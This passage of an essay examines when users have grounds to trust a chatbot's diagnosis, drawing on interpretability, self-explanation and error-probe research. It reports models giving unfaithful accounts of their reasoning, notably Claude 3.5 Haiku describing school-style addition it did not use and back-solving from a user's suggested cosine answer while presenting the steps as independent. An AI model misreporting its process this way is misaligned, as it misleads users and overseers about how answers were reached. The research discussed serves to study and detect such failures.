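Anyone can reveal this shortcut by swapping the names, but only if they suspect that the names affect the answer. Eshuijs and colleagues used their findings to build a tool that traces the attention heads' early decisions back to particular words. If a similar tool pointed to "space heater" in the breaker question, a tester would know to keep the heater and change the rest of the question.

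### Why a model's own account is not enough

Asking a model how it reached its answer is much easier than tracing its computation, but the model's account can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Their graph of the model's computation showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Combining the two gave 95. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

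Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give such explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Nothing in training made its explanations match the way it adds.

The model gave a false account of how it reached its answer, but the answer wasn't lucky. The school method it described does correctly explain why the sum is 95, so a child could learn to add from the reply.

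A false self-explanation does more harm when it hides an unsound method. In another test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it couldn't do directly and had no calculator for. The prompt said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, but according to the graph, it had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that one instead. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model calculated correctly whatever the user suggested.

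If the user's suggestion had been right, the model's answer would have been right too, and its written steps would have looked like independent confirmation. Someone who tells a chatbot they suspect the dryer is at fault could get the same false reassurance.

A model can also explain a rule correctly and then break it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained it correctly, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it paired "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

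The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also got about 27% of the questions on recognising examples wrong, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because it uses a scale where random guessing counts as 100%.

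Newer models probably do better than these, but the result still shows why a good general explanation of overloads is weak evidence that a chatbot has diagnosed a particular circuit correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call the models' understanding an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann object that GPT-4o explained the rule and spotted the error, so some part of the process behind its answers was working. The test can't show whether the model lacked a sound method for writing rhymes or had one and didn't use it.

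### Newer tests of self-explanations

More recent models' self-explanations are informative, though far from reliable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other AI models then predicted its answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The team measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

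(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, the result is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even stronger models. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

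But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that every predictor that used them got the prediction wrong. In one dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

This test measures whether an explanation helps to predict answers, not whether it describes the steps inside the model. Claude's account of 36 + 59 would do well on it, because the school method it describes predicts every sum that the model gets right. Someone worried about nearby errors, however, may find a good prediction more useful than an accurate account of the steps.

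Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used a more direct check, asking ten open models to label a text and then change it as little as possible so that their own label would flip. Each model then labelled the changed text. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers told the models to identify the important words first, the edits matched human judgements better but tended to flip the label less often, so they were less accurate as explanations of the models' own labels.

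The same check works for the breaker. The heater leaves 2.5 of the breaker's 15 amps, enough for a 300-watt dryer. If a chatbot that compares currents is asked how small the dryer would have to be to change its diagnosis, it should name a figure close to 300 watts. It should then give a different diagnosis for a dryer below that figure.

Self-explanations can also help people predict a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who read them predicted more accurately and felt more confident, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had changed the questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's self-explanations can vary from one run to the next, so one accurate explanation is weak evidence that others will be accurate. Asking for an explanation may also change how the model reaches its answer.

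Anthropic's research from July 2026 may explain why models' explanations of their own answers are partly accurate. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude can report on a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing runs automatically. If the step that decided an answer ran automatically, the model's account of it may be a guess.

### What sound circuitry requires

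Queloz and Beckmann propose a standard for judging how a model reached its answer. They call a model's internal structure "sound circuitry" if it matches the relevant part of the world closely enough, and not by accident, to justify trusting the model on a given task. They offer this as an account of what it means for an AI to understand something, but one can use the standard without accepting that account.

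Sound circuitry in a model helps only if the question activates it, or "recruits" it, as Queloz and Beckmann put it. For example, Llama-3, an open model from Meta, has many small arithmetic rules that each respond only to a limited range of numbers. A rule that would give the right result can fail to activate because the numbers fall outside its range.

The model must also apply the circuitry to the right facts. Researchers trained a small model on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it did worse when they forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that it hadn't learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map inside it, but on unfamiliar routes the model lost track of where the taxi was.

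Finally, the circuitry must control the output. Some models contain a circuit that correctly identifies whether an argument is logically valid. But if the argument makes an absurd claim, such as that apples are institutions, other parts of the model respond to that content and can override the circuit's correct result.

Anyone who claims that a model meets these conditions needs to state the range of cases and settings in which it does so, including how much intermediate reasoning the model is allowed to do. The preeclampsia graph supports trust only in similar diagnoses. A circuit of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B supports trust across a wider range, because the model uses it for many kinds of addition. For example, to find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which a later step converts to February.

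Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model applies that circuitry and bases its output on it. A model that always uses a crude method can have results as patchy as one that often fails to use an excellent method. More reasoning time might help the second model but would do little for the first.

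### Which failure is which kind of luck?

Each of these conditions can fail while the answer is still correct. The table lists an example of each failure from the breaker case, along with the kind of luck it seems to involve.

| What goes wrong | Example | Kind of luck |
|---|---|---|
| No sound circuitry is present | The model can't compare currents, and blames an overload whenever a heater is mentioned | Intervening |
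| The question doesn't recruit it | The model can compare currents, but this time relies on the heater habit | Intervening |
| The model applies it to the wrong facts | It counts the heater twice and gets 25 amps instead of 22.5 | Intervening |
| It doesn't control the output | The model gets 22.5 amps, but the heater habit determines the answer | Intervening |
| Its scope is too narrow | The model answers from the correct total, but would have ignored it if the user had written "blow dryer" | Environmental |

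The pure heater habit and the narrow scope match well. A film review with a fitting name also belongs with intervening luck if the name determined the answer. The other cases match less clearly.

If a model counts the heater twice, its answer still depends partly on the facts. With a 600-watt heater, it would calculate 10 amps and not give an overload as the cause. But with the original heater and a 240-watt dryer, it would again calculate 25 amps, and this time be wrong.

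An answer that both the calculation and the habit support is even harder to classify. If either alone would have produced "overload", neither is *the* reason for the answer. The two would disagree about the smaller dryer. If the model would follow the habit in that case, the user could easily have received a wrong answer, but the calculation may still have contributed to this one. The sheep and barn cases offer little guidance because each involves only one route to the belief.

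A user can also be lucky when the model meets every condition. Suppose the user mistakenly copies the wattage from an old dryer's label, and the new dryer happens to have the same wattage. The model adds correctly, but its answer is true only because the two wattages match. Sound circuitry makes only the step from the question to the answer reliable.

### Two ways to misread a circuit

Queloz and Beckmann warn against two mistakes in drawing conclusions from circuits. They call the first the localisation fallacy. Researchers commit this fallacy when they find that a model performs a task with a sound circuit, see that the circuit is inactive in other cases, and conclude that the model must be answering those cases without a sound method. The model may be using a different sound circuit in those cases.

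Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found many circuits for the same task in GPT-2. In the task, John and Mary go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". The researchers searched for circuits, small sets of connections that could do this with all the others switched off. Two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every example right but shared only 96 connections. The researchers then ran a series of 20 searches that discouraged overlap. The resulting sets averaged over 99% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

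Chen and colleagues also found three connections that could do the task 86.7% of the time by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The researchers did find good circuits without these connections when they split the task into its two sentence patterns. Still, a circuit that works with the rest of the model switched off may contribute little when the whole model is running.

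This limits what we can learn from a circuit about a particular answer. Finding a sound circuit that *could* have produced the answer doesn't show that it did. Suppressing the circuit is a better test, but if the answer stays the same, a backup may have taken over.

The second mistake, the heuristic exclusion fallacy, is to conclude that a whole method was unsound because the answer depended partly on a crude rule. For 36 + 59, neither the rough estimate nor the rule for the last digit could give the answer alone, but together they could.

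Whether a crude rule is good enough also depends on the question. A rough estimate of "about 20 amps" is enough to show that the heater and the 1,200-watt dryer overload a 15-amp breaker. An equally rough estimate would be useless for the 240-watt dryer, because the total is 14.5 amps, just under the limit. A judge who finds a rough estimate inside the model should therefore test it with totals close to 15 amps.

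Some shortcuts are still harmful. In the film-review model, the rest of the processing often failed to correct for the misleading name. To tell a useful rule from a harmful one, researchers need cases where the rule and the facts support different answers.

### The limits of the evidence

Attribution graphs leave a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce appears in the graph as "error", which nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't show why attention heads focus on a particular part of a prompt. In the cosine problem, the researchers could see that the model had used the user's suggestion, but not why its attention heads had focused on it.

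Because of the gaps, it is risky to conclude that the model skipped a step just because the graph doesn't show it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the cosine problem without a suggestion from the user, the graph showed no real calculation and the answer looked like a guess. Lindsey and colleagues still couldn't rule out a calculation that their method had missed. The same doubt would apply if a graph of the breaker answer showed no comparison of currents.

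Each graph also covers only one step of one response. In an example about a patient with a sudden headache, the researchers traced how the model produced the word "neck" in "neck stiffness", but not the explanation that followed. An explanation of why a breaker tripped may run to a hundred words, and the model may use a different process to name the cause than to explain it. Even when the method works, a trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it.

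Most of the detailed evidence comes from old or small models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far behind today's best models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to a model that handles both images and text, but it has only 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and human experts still had to work out the final circuit. Mayne and colleagues tested much stronger models, but without examining their internal workings.

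Queloz and Beckmann argue that the small models at least prove sound circuitry is possible. They also cite evidence that larger models tend to generalise better, partly because they have the capacity to learn methods for rarer tasks. That makes sound circuitry more likely in a frontier model, but it doesn't show that the model used it for a given answer.

They don't think researchers need to map a whole frontier model to make progress. It may be enough to study one type of task, combining the available evidence from inside the model with tests on new cases and reworded questions. Developers already include some findings about features and circuits in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that developers might one day use these cards to certify that sound circuitry governs a model's answers on particular tasks. Such a certificate would be useful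 to the breaker user only if it covered household electrical circuits, ordinary variations in wording, and the amount of reasoning the chatbot does by default.

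## Giving the user grounds to accept the answer

A sound answer doesn't by itself give the user a good reason to accept it. Ana's chatbot worked out the overload from the wattages, while Ben's attached a stock warning. But Ana can't see how her chatbot reached its answer, and she and Ben would give the same reasons for believing the explanation.

A user's grounds usually come from one of the four sources in this table, or from a mixture of them.

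| Ground | Example from the breaker case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | The chatbot's last twenty answers about household faults were right | Whether this question is like those twenty |
| Deference to an authority | The user believes the chatbot as they would believe an electrician | Whether the chatbot deserves this on household circuits |
| Independent checking | The user adds the currents and runs the dryer alone | Causes the user didn't think of testing |
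| Evidence from inside the model | Researchers report that the model compares currents with breaker ratings | Whether it did so this time, and whether the researchers are right |

### Why chatbots defeat the usual ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) discusses five things people consider when deciding whether to believe what they read online: the source's authority, its style, the plausibility of what it says, its accuracy on things they already know, and whether other sources agree. Magnus argues that none of these works well for a chatbot.

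A person's writing style is useful evidence of what they know, because someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. A language model can produce the same style whether or not the content is right. Plausibility still helps a reader reject absurd answers, but it gives little reason to accept the rest. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that may be reason enough to believe it, but a chatbot can present a guess in the same tone as a well-supported claim.

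Magnus uses "calibration" to mean testing a source on material you already know. It works for people because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where yours does. Magnus tried it with ChatGPT on the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and got fairly good answers. But the system often gave terrible answers about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. In one reply, it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone could spot that mistake from the name of the thesis, but most mistakes are less obvious.

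Later evidence has weakened the argument about authority the most. Magnus holds that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models how people talk but not the world they talk about. Magnus knew that a small model had learned to represent the board in Othello, but replied that this model, unlike a chatbot, had trained only on Othello games. The preeclampsia diagnosis counters this reply, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a general-purpose model and it represented the disease internally on the way to its answer. Calibration remains a problem even for much better models, which can answer three versions of a question correctly every time but fail on the fourth.

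Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. And if you are going to look in traditional sources as well, Magnus asks, "why consult the chatbot at all?" One good reason is that checking an explanation is often much easier than finding it. A user who has never heard of overloads wouldn't know what to look up. Once the chatbot suggests an overload, the user can find the breaker's rating and add two numbers.

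### Why a track record may not cover a new case

Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model's track record is too coarse a guide to a new case. They imagine a doctor who has a puzzling patient and an AI model that scores 95% on a test of medical diagnosis. She can't tell from the score whether the model is right about this patient, because a model can do well on a test by using shortcuts.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about why a breaker trips. The cause is an overload in 95 of them and a damaged cord in the other 5. A model that always answers "overload" scores 95%. A model that calculates the current but gets five oddly worded questions wrong also scores 95%. If a user has a damaged cord, the first model will give the wrong cause, while the second will probably give the right one.

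The doctor could check how well the model has done on similar patients. But which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has, which she is trying to find out. The breaker user can identify similar cases more easily, since two powerful appliances on one household circuit are a common combination. Still, if the cord is damaged, the user needs the model's record on damaged cords and doesn't know that this is the record to check.

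Queloz and Beckmann conclude that trusting a model in a new case requires something that persists from one case to the next, and therefore requires examining the process inside the model. Their argument is convincing when the only other evidence is a score, but less convincing when the model has been carefully tested. If a model's diagnosis changes whenever the relevant facts change, and stays the same when only the wording does, that record is evidence of a persistent process. Queloz and Beckmann accept such tests as partial evidence when nobody can inspect the model.

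### When to defer to an AI

Most people defer to an electrician without checking the electrician's reasoning, and this is often sensible. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when it would be rational to defer to an AI in the same way.

According to the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, a user should let a reliable AI's output *replace* their own reasons. Suppose the AI is right about breakers 95% of the time and the user 60%. If the user overrules the AI on a hunch, they will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

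Lange objects that the AI may not have considered everything the user knows, although its success can lead people to assume it has. It also shows fewer signs of trouble than a human expert, who may hesitate or contradict themselves. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict has no basis for questioning it.

Lange therefore proposes that the output should *add* to the user's reasons. The user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider in any of four conditions:

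- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system. The user's breaker might be in a factory, when testers tried only household circuits.
- **Signs of unreliability:** the system shows bias or keeps making the same error, such as blaming an overload for every trip.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or system disagrees. An electrician might blame the cord.
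- **New evidence:** the user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as a scorch mark on the plug that the question didn't mention.

This is good advice for a user who notices one of these things, but Ben has no electrician to ask and no scorch mark, and a single correct warning doesn't look like bias. So he would defer to his chatbot just as Ana defers to hers. Someone with no relevant evidence of their own would behave much the same under Lange's view as under preemptionism.

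Lange could reply that Ben shouldn't have treated his chatbot as an authority. To qualify as one, a system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Lange thinks few current systems meet these requirements, and that narrow medical imaging systems come closest. Models have become more accurate since October 2025, but Ben couldn't tell from greater accuracy alone that his answer was a stock warning.

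### Is reliability enough without transparency?

If having good grounds for believing a chatbot's answer requires knowing how the model reached it, hardly anyone has them. Some philosophers reply that the process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone can follow it.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a view of this kind called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. The rival view, which Durán calls transparency, requires that someone has shown how the algorithm produced the output and that the person has reason to think this is how it happened.

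Durán treats reliability as a propensity, so it depends on what the algorithm would usually do over a suitable range of cases as well as on what it has done so far. There are three types of evidence for it. Developers can test the system's technical performance, for instance on new data. Experts can build established knowledge of the subject into the system. A wider community can debate the results and try to repeat them.

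*Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier defence of the view for computer simulations, uses an espresso machine to explain why reliability is valuable. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but a good machine will probably make another tomorrow. Likewise, Ana and Ben have the same correct explanation today, but Ana's next question about a breaker is more likely than Ben's to get a correct answer.

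Durán also gives an example in which transparency doesn't help. Two computer scientists trained a network that sorted identity photos into criminals and non-criminals with high accuracy. Looking inside the network would show how it used facial measurements such as the distance between the eyes, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to believe that a person with those measurements is a criminal. Durán thinks the network isn't reliable in the relevant sense either, because it has no basis in what researchers know about crime.

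The example is an objection to merely exposing a mechanism, but not to Queloz and Beckmann's demand that the mechanism match the part of the world in question, since the network would fail that test too. Evidence that a model compares currents could even be one of Durán's signs of reliability. The two approaches differ mainly on whether such evidence is necessary.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that full transparency isn't necessary because human experts don't offer it. A neuroradiologist can support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on a scan, her training and her record. Much of her thinking is hidden even from her, so she can't be certain that the plaques are what led her to the diagnosis, but people still reasonably trust her.

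But Peters expressly denies that verified reliability is enough. Peters argues that scientists can trust the developers of an opaque model if the developers ensure that it is accurate, verified by AI experts, designed with help from specialists in the subject, and monitored and corrected. The developers must also provide explanations of its outputs that are understandable and faithful enough to how it works. Peters therefore requires some transparency, but not full transparency.

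The case for reliability is convincing if "reliable" means reliable on the user's kind of question. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often differed from those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. But "true most of the time" is a weaker standard than safety, because the algorithm may give a wrong answer to a question that differs from the user's by one word.

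### Detectors that read a model's internal states

One way to catch such errors is with a detector, usually called a probe, that reads the numbers inside a model and estimates whether an answer is wrong. To train one, researchers have the model answer many questions, mark the answers right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict those marks from the internal numbers. They don't need to know what the numbers mean. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a detector that scores each token as the model writes, to flag invented names and other entities.

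Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the chance that the detector gives a randomly picked correct answer a better score than a randomly picked incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Detectors can do very well on questions like those they trained on. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), they scored 0.904 to 0.925 on one set of questions and at least 0.997 on another. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), scores on financial questions were lower, at 0.73 to 0.79. That paper also looked at questions that a model had answered the same way all eight times, where asking again would not expose an error. Detectors still scored 0.70 to 0.73 on these questions in one of the datasets.

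A different design doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes detectors that use the internal states of a second model as it processes the answer and a source text. The detectors scored 0.879 to 0.894 at identifying whether the text supported the answer.

Detectors do worse on new material. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained detectors to predict a small model's errors before it began to answer, then tested them on other question collections of the same general kind. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained detectors on trivia in three small models and tested them on two other collections. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did something similar with a set of questions about common misconceptions.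 The table shows the AUROC for each.

| Detector | Same collection | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Jafar and colleagues, medical questions | 0.624 | 0.558 |
| Jafar and colleagues, reading comprehension | 0.759 | 0.709 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, trivia | 0.69–0.76 | 0.68–0.74 and 0.57–0.68 |
| *The Confidence Manifold*, misconceptions | 0.71–0.94 | 0.39–0.66 |

When Jafar and colleagues trained a detector on several collections at once and kept only 250 of the 2,560 internal numbers, scores on an unseen collection rose to 0.689 for medical questions and 0.807 for reading comprehension. Keeping 250 numbers at random did almost as well, so most of the gain came from making the detector simpler. But detectors trained on medical questions did no better than chance on reading comprehension, and vice versa.

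Part of the trouble is that a detector can learn to recognise something other than correctness. Bhandari and colleagues point out that right and wrong answers in a collection may differ in length or phrasing, which a detector can pick up on. It may also learn to recognise hard questions, which doesn't help it distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more hopeful account, in which models contain some signals of truth that hold across many subjects and others that hold only in one. A detector that found the general signals would work better on new subjects.

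A high score on trivia is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would do on breakers. Its developers would have to test it on household faults.

### How a filter makes a belief safer

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot answers 100 nearby questions about breakers. It answers 80 soundly, by comparing the currents with the breaker's rating. The other 20 answers are unsound, meaning either wrong or right only by accident. A detector passes 90% of the sound answers and 20% of the unsound ones, and the user believes only the answers that pass.

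The detector passes 72 of the 80 sound answers (80 × 0.9) and 4 of the 20 unsound ones (20 × 0.2). The unsound share of the answers the user believes falls from 20% to about 5% (4 of 76), but the user also loses 8 sound answers.

The chatbot is no better than before, but the user's way of forming beliefs has changed, because the user now believes the chatbot's output only if it passes the detector. Suppose the user could easily have written "blow dryer", and the chatbot would then have wrongly blamed the cord. Without the detector, the user would have formed a false belief, but if the detector catches the error, the user forms no belief. A missing belief doesn't count against safety, so the user's actual belief is safer.

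This works only if the filter is a stable part of the method. A user who reads the warning and believes the answer anyway is using the same method as before. If the user could easily have left the filter off, some nearby situations have no filter. The 5% figure is also only an average, so the belief may still be unsafe if the four unsound answers that get through are to questions almost identical to the user's.

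The detector in the example also performs better than most real detectors do on new material. With a single pass mark, its AUROC is (1 + 0.9 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.85. The next table shows how weaker detectors would perform if they also passed 90% of the sound answers.

| AUROC | Unsound answers passed | Total passed | Unsound share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4 of 20 | 76 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 6 of 20 | 78 | 8% |
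| 0.70 | 10 of 20 | 82 | 12% |
| 0.55 | 16 of 20 | 88 | 18% |
| 0.50 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 20% |

Another limitation of the detectors in the table of results is that researchers trained them to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a stock warning that happened to fit would count as right. Suppose 10 of the 20 unsound answers are wrong, the other 10 are right by accident, and the detector treats all right answers alike. It then passes 72 sound answers, 9 that are right by accident and 2 that are wrong. Wrong answers fall from 10% of all answers to about 2% of those that pass, but answers that are right by accident rise slightly, from 10% to about 11%. Such a detector protects users from false beliefs but not from intervening luck. To catch Ben's warning, researchers would have to train a detector on examples of sound and unsound *methods*, which are much harder to label.

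### A filter the user never hears of

Suppose the company runs the detector without telling users. When an answer fails, they see only a request to try again later. Do they have better grounds for believing an answer that passes?

Durán's view implies that the user can be justified in accepting the answer if the whole system that produced it, including the filter, is reliable on such questions. The user doesn't have to know why it is reliable. Pritchard's newspaper reader is in a similar position. Few people who read the lottery result could describe how the paper checks it, but they know the result.

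Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) hold in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that an accurate output can still leave a user without adequate grounds to rely on it. They say a trustworthy system must, among other things, communicate the limits of its competence and let users inspect and challenge its answers. They draw on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must show some sign of being right that the inquirer can detect. The hidden filter doesn't meet this standard because it gives the user no such sign.

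If the company switched the filter off overnight, the user would believe the chatbot the next morning just as before and would give the same reasons. So if grounds are the reasons for which a person accepts something, the filter was never one of them, and it only removed luck. Removing luck is still valuable, and for a reliabilist it may make the difference between a lucky true belief and knowledge, but it doesn't help the user decide whether to believe the chatbot.

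The newspaper reader can rely on the paper's reputation, which proofreaders the reader never thinks about helped to earn. A new user of the chatbot has no such reputation to rely on. A hidden filter could indirectly give users grounds to accept the chatbot's answers if they noticed over several months that it was rarely wrong. On Belkoniene's account, understanding requires good reason to expect a correct explanation, so this experience could help a user understand, but the filter alone could not.

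The opposite case, in which a company advertises a filter that doesn't work, is worse. Its users would have a reason to believe the answers, but their beliefs would be no safer than before.

### Taking the developer's word for it

If a company tells users about its filter, or states in its system card that the model answers questions about breakers by comparing currents, users have one more claim to take on trust. Hardly any of them can repeat the research, so a user who doubted the chatbot now has to rely on the developer's word.

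Users still gain something from the report, because it and the chatbot can go wrong in different ways. A question that says "blow dryer" may confuse the model, but it doesn't change what researchers have already written in a system card. People can also answer for the report. Peters argues that developers are responsible for an opaque model because they choose its training data, test it and correct it. If they publish their methods, outsiders can try to repeat the results, which is one of Durán's signs of reliability.

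A report can be useful even if the user doubts it. In the invented example, suppose the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the detector works as described and a 20% chance that it is worthless. The user should then expect about 8% of the passed answers to be unsound (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%), compared with 5% if the detector works and 20% if it is worthless.

But a company that sells a model has a reason to describe it favourably. Magnus also points out that developers keep adjusting chatbots between major updates, so a report may describe a version the user no longer has.

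Interpretability results can still be useful to people who take them on trust. Nero could rely on a clerk who didn't know what a breaker box was, because an investigator had examined the house. A system card can serve the user in the same way if someone competent examined the model and others were free to expose mistakes. Without outside scrutiny, the user has only the word of the company selling the model.

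### What happened when users saw internal measurements

Instead of asking people to trust a report, developers could show them what is going on inside a model. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tried this with 80 participants. Each wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support, then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Before the conversation, 42 participants saw a diagram that predicted the chatbot's traits, including empathy, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

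To make the predictions, the researchers had instructed a small model to behave in opposite ways, such as warmly and coldly, and recorded how its internal activity differed. They then measured how far each participant's instructions pushed the activity in one direction or the other.

Afterwards, participants who had seen the diagram rated their trust in the chatbot at an average of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group. But they were no more confident than the other group that they could predict unintended behaviour. They didn't revise their instructions more often, and their chatbots ended up with similar traits. They still rated the diagram's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

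The study gives only weak evidence that the diagram raised trust. The difference in trust was the only statistically significant result among ten comparisons of the groups' survey answers (p = .042), and one such result in ten would not be very surprising by chance alone. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much their trust *changed* during the study. There was no sign that the diagram gave people more confidence in their predictions.

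Participants had something to learn from the diagram. Their guesses differed significantly from the internal measurements on 11 of 15 traits, and they expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the measurements indicated. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw in the diagram that these weren't a priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. But the measurements were better for some traits than others. The weakest, for hallucination (the tendency to make things up), accounted for only 34% of the variation when the researchers tested it on instructions that asked for different amounts of the trait.

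If a display like this gives people grounds to accept an answer, a bad reading should lower their trust as much as a good reading raises it. Researchers could test this by showing some breaker users a warning that the model had ignored the wattages, and others a message that it had used them. If both groups trusted the answer more than people who saw nothing, the display would be raising trust regardless of what it showed. The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, making people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

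### Grounds for an explanation and a grasp of it

If an excellent laboratory certified that the model diagnoses household circuits soundly, even the tenant who has no idea what an amp is would have very good grounds for accepting "overload". But the tenant wouldn't learn how currents add up from the certificate, or from any other evidence about the model.

Ben has the opposite problem if he grasps the explanation but his only reason to apply it to his own circuit is a stock warning. He needs evidence about the circuit or the chatbot, which a clearer explanation of overloads would not provide.

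Independent checking is the only one of the four grounds that also exercises the user's grasp of the explanation. Ben has to use the explanation when he adds the two currents and compares the total with 15 amps. He also has to understand how a damaged cord would behave differently in order to see why he should test the dryer alone. A chatbot that shows the sum and suggests the test therefore helps him more than one that displays a confidence score.

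Users can't always check an answer themselves. A patient who can't run a laboratory test at home may have to rely on a doctor, a detector or a published evaluation to decide whether to accept a diagnosis. Like the tenant, the patient may then know the explanation without understanding it.
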